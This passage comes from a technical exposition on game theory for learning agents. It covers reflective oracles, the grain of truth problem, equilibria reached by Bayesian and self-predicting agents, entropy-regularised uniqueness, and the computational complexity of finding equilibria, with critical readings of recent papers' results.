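   - If M tosses a coin that leads to N with probability r and to N′ otherwise, eval′(M) = r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′).
   - If M consults the oracle, the same formula holds with the oracle's probability of answering 1 in place of r.
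3. These conditions either fix a number or leave it free between 0 and 1. Each set f(query, eval) is therefore a product of points and intervals, so it is non-empty, closed and convex.
4. The map f has a closed graph. Each equation for eval′ involves finitely many numbers, so it survives limits. If eval(M) is above p in the limit, it is above p from some point in the sequence onwards, so query′(M, p) is 1 from there on and in the limit. The case below p is the same, and if eval(M) equals p there is nothing to check.
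5. By the Kakutani–Fan theorem, some pair (query, eval) belongs to f(query, eval). Let the oracle answer with the probabilities that query gives.
6. By induction on T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. If M is certain to halt with 0 or 1, these bounds meet as T grows, and eval(M) is the true probability. The conditions on query are then the definition of a reflective oracle.

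Compactness, convexity and the fixed-point theorem are straightforward here, but continuity holds only because of how the proof is set up. For example, a program might repeat one query until the answer is 1 and then output 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability δ, the program is certain to output 1 when δ is positive, but never halts when δ = 0. The probability of outputting 1 therefore jumps at δ = 0, as the payoff did in the stopping problem. The proof avoids calculating this probability directly by using conditions that each cover a single step. When δ is positive, these conditions force eval to be 1 for this program. When δ = 0, they require only that eval stays the same around the loop, so they allow every value, including 1, the limit as δ approaches 0.

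*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed proof that covers programs with any finite number of possible outputs. Here eval(M) is a point in a simplex instead of a point in an interval. If a program sometimes fails to halt, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the outputs, so every program's output probabilities sum to 1.

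For some finite sets of queries, Nash's theorem is enough to show that suitable oracle answers exist. Suppose the programs in n queries consult the oracle at most B times each, and only about those n queries. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria give the oracle's answers. For each query (M, p), a main player earns M's probability of outputting 1 if it picks 1, and p if it picks 0. A program may need several independent answers to one query, so B further players copy the main player's probabilities, and B more keep the copies accurate by playing a variant of matching pennies against the copying players. For the self-negating program, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players.

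### Nash equilibria among programs

Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 and its payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that simulates the agent's world once with action 1 and once with action 0, obtains payoffs u₁ and u₀, and outputs 1 with probability (1 + u₁ − u₀)/2. Averaged over the simulations, E's probability of outputting 1 is above ½ exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent therefore consults the oracle about (E, ½) and plays the answer. The simulation ends even if the world contains other agents that do the same, because each agent consults the oracle once and does not run the others.

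Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the resulting action probabilities are a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the agents' queries. In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let p and q be the probabilities that Even and Odd play heads. Even's program E outputs 1 with probability (1 + q − (1 − q))/2 = q, and Odd's outputs 1 with probability 1 − p. The oracle's answers are therefore consistent only at the game's equilibrium, p = q = ½. All the randomness in the agents' actions comes from the oracle.

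Conversely, every equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. If two drivers each earn 1 when they choose the same side of the road, the oracle determines which side they choose. Drivers with different oracles might choose different sides, so the theorem requires all agents to consult the same one.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extends the result to computable games that go on forever, with discounting and finitely many agents, actions and observations. In every such game, some programs that use the oracle are best replies to one another. Leike and colleagues add that these agents act optimally even after histories that never arise in play. This claim needs care when agents have private information, because their beliefs are undefined after histories of probability zero, and a program that tries to estimate those beliefs may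 never halt. The Nash equilibrium is unaffected, because no agent can reach such a history by deviating alone.

### The grain of truth problem

The agents so far know one another's programs. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer studied agents in a repeated game who have only beliefs about one another, update them by Bayes' rule and play best replies to them. They proved that play comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium if each agent's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Such an agent learns to predict the others, and a best reply to nearly correct predictions is nearly a best reply to the others' actual strategies.

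It is hard to find a class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same class. Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Strategy t cooperates until round t or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. One further strategy defects only after someone else has. Once anyone has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best reply is to defect as well. Until then, an agent only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first, so its best reply is always in the class. According to Leike and colleagues, the class loses this property if we add the strategy "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last action.

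Enlarging the class step by step does not work either, because adding one agent's best reply changes the other agent's beliefs and therefore its best reply, which may again lie outside the class (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025). The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no agent can give each member a positive probability.

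Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in repeated games such as matching pennies, no class can have all of four properties:

- Agents learn to predict one another.
- The class contains simple modifications of its members, such as swapping the two actions.
- For every policy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability ε.
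- The class contains an approximate best reply for each agent.

Roughly, suppose Even's policy has such a deterministic counterpart. The opposite of that counterpart is also in the class, and Odd might play it. Even must then learn to predict and match Odd, but at every step Even plays the wrong side with probability above ε.

This result does not apply to the policies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle, because they lack the third property. Wyeth and colleagues number all the programs and define a policy that, in round t, consults the oracle about the tth program and tends to do the opposite of what it would do. If the tth program is deterministic, the policy certainly takes the other action in round t. So no deterministic policy in the class takes only actions that this one might take.

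The class does contain its own best replies. The programs can be numbered, so one can give each a positive weight and average their predictions. The oracle fills in the probabilities of programs that fail to halt, which ensures that the class contains this average, or a policy that serves equally well as a belief. The class also contains a best reply to the average, although the proof has to deal with ties. A program can estimate the payoffs of two actions ever more precisely, but if they are equal it can never settle the comparison. The oracle answers the query (E, ½) at once, and in a tie either answer is right.

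Foster and Young proved a different impossibility result in 2001. They change each payoff in a game like matching pennies by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. With probability 1, Bayesian agents are then never exactly indifferent, so they never randomise, and they fail either to predict one another or to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their agents face only countably many possible games, whereas the random changes range over all real numbers. The positive result thus depends on exact ties in value between actions, which, they add, the oracle can create through its choices for programs that do not halt.

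### Learning to play an equilibrium

Wyeth and colleagues use this class to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. In a computable repeated game whose payoffs and past actions the agents know, Bayesian agents with beliefs over the class eventually play much like an approximate Nash equilibrium, however small the tolerance. In repeated matching pennies, agents that care almost only about the current round end up playing heads about half the time, even though a Bayesian agent always has a deterministic best reply. That reply may lie outside the class, where the other agent could not learn to predict it.

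A grain of truth does not guarantee equilibrium if the agents do not know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, agent 1 plays heads, heads, tails over and over in matching pennies, and agent 2 always plays heads. Agent 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always playing heads. Agent 2 could also win every round by playing the opposite of agent 1's sequence. But each believes that departing from its routine will very probably bring a payoff of 0 forever, so neither departs and neither learns that its belief is wrong.

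Agents escape such traps if they explore by *Thompson sampling*. At intervals, each agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts optimally for that environment until the next draw. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents do this, then in any computable game, for any ε > 0, the probability that a given agent's policy is within ε of a best reply tends to 1. The agents need not know at the start that other agents exist. They do not learn what would happen after histories they never see, so they may still act poorly there.

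### What limit-computable means

A quantity is *limit-computable* if some program produces a sequence of estimates that converges to it. The program need not give any bound on the error, so nobody can tell from the estimates how close they are. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, by searching for it:

1. Number all the queries. At stage k, consider the finitely many tables that give each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.
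2. Run each program in these queries for k steps, and reject any table that the results contradict.
3. Extend an acceptable table to stage k + 1 by adding a query and adjusting the earlier entries slightly. If no extension is acceptable, go back and try another table.

Because a reflective oracle exists, some chain of tables can be extended forever. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search revises its choice at each stage only finitely often and settles on a chain whose limit is a reflective oracle. But a table that has been extended through a million stages may still not be extendable forever.

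No program can calculate every answer probability of a reflective oracle to within 1/3. Suppose one could. Let M use it to estimate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, ½), and output 0 if the estimate is above ½ and 1 otherwise. M is deterministic and always halts, so the oracle must give the correct answer, 0 or 1, with certainty. But an estimate within 1/3 of that certainty makes M output the opposite of the oracle's answer, so the answer is wrong, a contradiction. The self-negating program caused no contradiction because it received one random answer from the oracle, not the probability of that answer.

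A real agent could run the search for an hour and use the current table, but that table may be wrong by an unknown amount. Two agents that stop at different times may also hold different tables, whereas the theorems assume a shared oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. With finitely many queries and a bounded number of consultations, any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can calculate the answers, but the agents are then solving a finite game.

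### Agents that predict themselves

The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues follow causal decision theory, which means they calculate what would happen if their own action changed and everyone else's stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they observe, and treat their choices as evidence about the world. Such an agent holds beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which includes the agent itself. If it thinks another agent may run the same program, it treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate.

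Meulemans and colleagues also introduce the *reflective universal inductor*, an alternative to the reflective oracle, and prove that it exists. It is a predictor whose beliefs cover every computable universe and also universes whose agents use the same predictor. Agents that rely on it have a grain of truth about one another.

The paper uses *subjective embedded equilibrium* in place of Nash equilibrium. Each agent's policy must be a best reply to the agent's own beliefs, counting its action as evidence, and those beliefs must give the right probabilities for what actually happens. In the approximate version, the probabilities may be off by ε. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents in a known repeated game reach the approximate version, for any ε, if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and don't rule out any history. If an agent's beliefs treat its own policy and the others' as independent,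 the definition reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's, and some Nash equilibrium produces the same play.

Otherwise the outcomes can differ. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Two identical agents play the game repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same distribution. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution would have defected in every round so far, against an opponent that did the same.

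1. After a run of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has probability α/(α + (1 − α)m), because a copy was certain to make the same choices.
2. Call this probability β. By the agent's reckoning, cooperating instead of defecting makes the other's cooperation more likely by β. The agent's expected payoff is twice that likelihood if it cooperates, and 1 plus twice that likelihood if it defects. Cooperating is therefore better exactly when 2β is above 1.
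3. With α = 0.2, this happens once m falls below ¼. The agents defect until then and cooperate forever after. If m never falls below ¼, they always defect.

Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, and which one occurs depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favors a large α, since a universe with two identical agents has a description about half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

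Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. Each agent here believes that its defection would coincide with the other's, but neither defects, so the belief is never tested. Whether the belief is reasonable depends on the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, which also leads to different verdicts on the forgetful agent. Two agents that run the same deterministic program on the same inputs cannot choose differently, but agents that are merely similar can keep holding the belief even if it is false.

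Meulemans and colleagues define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which all agents share one distribution over the universes that a deviation might reveal. This gives a common standard for judging deviations. Their agents reach this equilibrium only under additional conditions. When agents also have private observations and do not know the game, the paper proves convergence only to a subjective version of correlated equilibrium, in which each agent's past observations act as a private signal.

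## What an existence proof leaves undecided

An existence proof usually leaves open which equilibrium the agents will reach and how to find it. Compactness guarantees only that some subsequence converges, and different subsequences can converge to different equilibria. A bonus for random play can make the equilibrium unique, but the proofs require a large bonus. Computing an equilibrium is hard in general, though much easier when policies may depend on the number of steps played.

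### Two limits from one sequence of games

Two agents take turns choosing A or B, agent 1 in odd rounds and agent 2 in even rounds. Neither observes the other's choices or its own rewards. An agent that chooses A gets 0.5 immediately. Either way, it gets 1 in the next round if the other agent then chooses differently. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the next choice will be B, choosing A is worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 and choosing B is worth 0. If the next choice will be A, choosing A is worth 0.5 and choosing B is worth 0.9. So each agent wants to choose the opposite of the other's next choice.

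If the agents don't randomise, the endless game has exactly two equilibria. In one, agent 1 always chooses A and agent 2 always chooses B, and in the other they swap roles. The agent that chooses A earns 1.4 per turn and the other earns 0.9.

Now cut the game off after H rounds:

1. Nothing follows the last round, so the agent that moves there chooses A.
2. The agent that moves just before it therefore chooses B, the one before that chooses A, and so on back to the first round.
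3. So the agent with the last move chooses A on all its turns. This is agent 2 if H is even and agent 1 if H is odd.

This is the only equilibrium of each shortened game, apart from what agents would do after their own mistakes, and there we can let them choose the same way. As H grows, agent 1's probability of choosing A in the first round runs 1, 0, 1, 0, … without converging. The limits over even H and over odd H are two different equilibria of the endless game. The truncation proof that Xie and colleagues use for language-model agents requires only one convergent subsequence, so it works with either. Truncation also misses an equilibrium of this game in which both agents always choose A with probability 7/9. Each choice is then worth 0.7, so neither agent can gain by changing.

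### The cost of the worse equilibrium

Suppose two agents each play left or right. Each earns 1 if both play left, 0.7 if both play right and 0 if they differ. Both playing left and both playing right are equilibria, with total payoffs of 2 and 1.4.

Xie and colleagues measure learning by how far the agents' total payoff falls short of a reference policy's, summed over all training iterations. They prove that this loss grows in proportion to the number of iterations if training keeps landing on the worse of two equilibria with at least some fixed probability. If training lands on "right" a quarter of the time in this game, the agents lose 0.15 per iteration on average, or 150 over 1,000 iterations. They are at an equilibrium at every iteration, so no agent could gain by deviating alone.

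The result follows directly from the assumption that the bad choice persists. Agents that settled on "right" for good would lose 0.6 per iteration, so the loss does not depend on switching. Switching causes a separate loss when the agents don't switch together, because an agent that plays left against one that plays right earns nothing.

### How much randomness makes the equilibrium unique

Xie and colleagues propose rewarding randomness so that agents don't have to choose between equilibria. The *entropy* of a choice measures how random it is, and is largest when all actions are equally likely. If an agent in a single round receives a bonus of α times the entropy of its choice, it does best by playing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), as in the entropy-regularised equilibrium at temperature α.

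At low temperatures the left–right game has three such equilibria: one near "both left", one near "both right" and one in between. The last two merge and disappear when the temperature α reaches about 0.261, though a general argument guarantees a unique equilibrium only when α is above 0.425. In the remaining equilibrium, each agent plays left with probability about 0.975 and earns about 0.95 when α is 0.261. When α is 0.425, it plays left with probability about 0.85 and earns about 0.75.

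For endless games the proven threshold is far higher. With N agents and rewards of size at most R, the theorem requires

α > N(2 − γ)R / (2(1 − γ)²).

For two agents, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 110. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, expected payoffs lie between 0 and 10, so at α = 110 the best action is at most e^(10/110), or about 1.1, times as likely as the worst. An agent with two actions therefore plays the better one with probability at most 0.523, even when their expected payoffs differ by the full 10. With γ = 0.99 the threshold is 10,100. The theorem also covers only agents without private information, because with private information a tiny change in one agent's policy can greatly change another's beliefs.

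A unique equilibrium may also be a poor one. Suppose each of two agents can take a safe option worth 0.8 or join a project that gives 1 to each if both join and 0 to an agent that joins alone. Without randomising, the game has two equilibria, one where both join and a worse one where both play safe. At temperature α = 0.3 only one equilibrium is left, in which each agent joins with probability about 0.08 and has an expected payoff of about 0.74. McKelvey and Palfrey, who introduced this kind of equilibrium in 1995, showed that in almost all finite games the path of equilibria that starts at very high temperatures leads to a single Nash equilibrium as α falls to 0. Following this path is a way to select an equilibrium without permanent randomness, but in this game it leads to both agents playing safe.

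Xie and colleagues also give a sharper condition, α > L, where L measures how strongly the agents' policies affect one another's incentives. They describe games with L = 0 as fully cooperative. The left–right game is also fully cooperative, but its L is 0.425 and it has three equilibria at low temperatures.

They could estimate L only in a small experiment, in which two language models played a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players see each other's cards but not their own. The language models were frozen, and only a small added network learned. The lowest temperature minus the estimate of L settled at 0.074, which the paper takes as a certificate of uniqueness. But the paper's default lowest temperature is 0.01, and at that temperature a difference of 0.074 would require a negative estimate of L. The scores are better evidence that the bonus helps. Over five training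 runs, the agents averaged 18.7 with the bonus and 14.3 without it. Temperatures four times as high raised the reported difference to 0.118 but cut the score to 15.4.

### Benchmark results

Xie and colleagues built a system on this theory with a coordinator and three executors. The coordinator sends a message of at most 70 tokens, the executors answer independently, and the coordinator combines their answers. One version keeps the executors frozen and learns which settings, such as the sampling temperature, each should use. With three 4-billion-parameter models, it beat the best comparable baseline by 4.3 percentage points on average over six benchmarks of mathematics, logic puzzles and planning. The other version, which fine-tunes the executors, beat the best comparable fine-tuned group by 8.5 points.

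These gains include the effects of using more agents and more attempts. The paper separates them for the frozen version, with these average accuracies:

| | One attempt | Several attempts, best selected |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 76.4% | 77.9% |
| Three agents, fixed settings | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| Three agents, learned settings | 79.8% | 81.2% |

Learning the settings added 1.3 points with one attempt and 1.8 with several. The fine-tuned version averages 79.8% on the same benchmarks, only slightly more than three agents average with fixed settings and several attempts.

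It is also unclear how much a unique equilibrium contributed to the gains. The experiments used temperatures between 0.01 and 0.1, but nobody checked whether these met the condition for uniqueness on the benchmarks, because calculating L for full language models required too much computing power. Xie and colleagues instead monitored how far the policies drifted during training, and they acknowledge that small drift does not imply uniqueness.

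### Computing an equilibrium

Computer scientists classify the search for equilibria using a problem about paths in a huge directed graph. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a short program finds a node's neighbours. The problem is to find another end of a path, given a node where one path starts. Another end must exist because the path has to stop somewhere, but the path may first pass through exponentially many nodes. The class *PPAD* contains the search problems that reduce to this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-hard problem or proved that none exists.

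Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-complete. A discounted game with one state is a repeated one-shot game, so finding a stationary equilibrium of a discounted game is at least as hard. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) and *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) prove that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is no harder when there are finitely many states.

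The problem stays hard in *perfect-information* games, where only one agent acts in each state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves this for two players, a discount factor of ½ and some fixed error. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, add three results:

- For two players, finding an exact stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and some equilibrium has rational probabilities if the numbers that define the game are rational.
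- Finding an approximate one is PPAD-hard for any error below about 0.0006, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1.
- Some three-player games have only irrational stationary equilibria. With four players, finding an exact one is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given number, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

The difficulty in perfect-information games comes from requiring stationary policies. If policies may also depend on the step number, an approximate equilibrium can be found quickly by cutting the game off after H steps and working backwards from the last step, with the agent that acts in each state choosing its best action. No agent can then gain more than γᴴ in the endless game by changing its policy, on the scale from 0 to 1. This bound is below 0.0005 for γ = ½ and H = 11, and below 0.01 for γ = 0.99 and H = 459.

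When several agents act at once, each step of this method requires a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, which is again PPAD-hard to find. A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to find, because linear programming can compute one for each one-shot game. If policies may depend on the step, truncation therefore produces approximate coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor. If policies must be stationary, the problem is PPAD-hard. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) prove that it remains so even in two-player games where one player controls all changes of state. In these games, low-regret learning efficiently finds a coarse correlated equilibrium if the players share a random seed, drawn before play, that selects a stationary policy for each.

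Part of this hardness is conditional. If agents need only be close to their best reply on average over the starting state, the proofs for a fixed error assume the *PCP-for-PPAD conjecture*. The conjecture is, roughly, that satisfying all but a small fixed share of a problem's constraints is PPAD-hard. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture's original form, but still treats the conjecture as a hypothesis.

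Truncation is much less practical when agents have private information, because they must respond to whole histories, and the number of histories multiplies with every round. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) studies equilibria in which a mediator draws a complete plan for each agent and tells each agent only its own. The paper shows that finding an exact equilibrium of this kind is in PPAD, but it measures difficulty relative to the size of the whole game tree, which grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

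Selecting among equilibria can be harder still. Each equilibrium of a typical finite game has an *index*, a number from topology that is either +1 or −1. The indices sum to 1, so an equilibrium with a positive index always exists. In the left–right game, the two equilibria in which nobody randomises have index +1 and the mixed one has index −1. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) shows that finding an equilibrium with a positive index is complete for a complexity class that contains PPAD and may be larger.

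### What training can converge to

A developer may object that we learn little about trained agents from existence theorems, since training may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. The GANs that Farnia and Ozdaglar tested produced good images at points that were not equilibria. The hardness results strengthen the objection, because a training method that reached an approximate stationary equilibrium in polynomial time in every discounted game could be used to solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

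Proofs that no equilibrium exists are more directly useful than existence proofs, because they show that training cannot reach an exact equilibrium, however long the run or small the step size. In the guessing game with the forgetful agent, gradient training can still come to rest where both agents play left with probability ½. The flat training curves would suggest convergence to an equilibrium, but the forgetful agent could double its payoff by always playing left. The useful remedy is to change the game, for example by giving that agent one bit of memory.

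A proof that an exact equilibrium exists matters much less if approximate equilibria exist for every positive ε. Two softmax networks playing the prisoner's dilemma have no exact equilibrium, but training can bring them as close to mutual defection as anyone could measure.

For some games, theorems do show that training reaches an approximate equilibrium. In a *potential game*, one function of the joint policy rises whenever an agent improves its own payoff, as happens when all agents share one payoff. Barakat and colleagues prove that gradient training with exact gradients reaches an ε-equilibrium in these games in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many steps. If the agents must estimate the gradients from their own play, the number of samples grows roughly like 1/ε⁵, so halving ε takes about 32 times as many samples.

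Learning agents can still reach different equilibria depending on where they start. In the left–right game, playing left is better when the other agent plays left with probability above 7/17, or about 0.41. If both agents start above that probability, they learn to play left, and if both start below it, they learn to play right.
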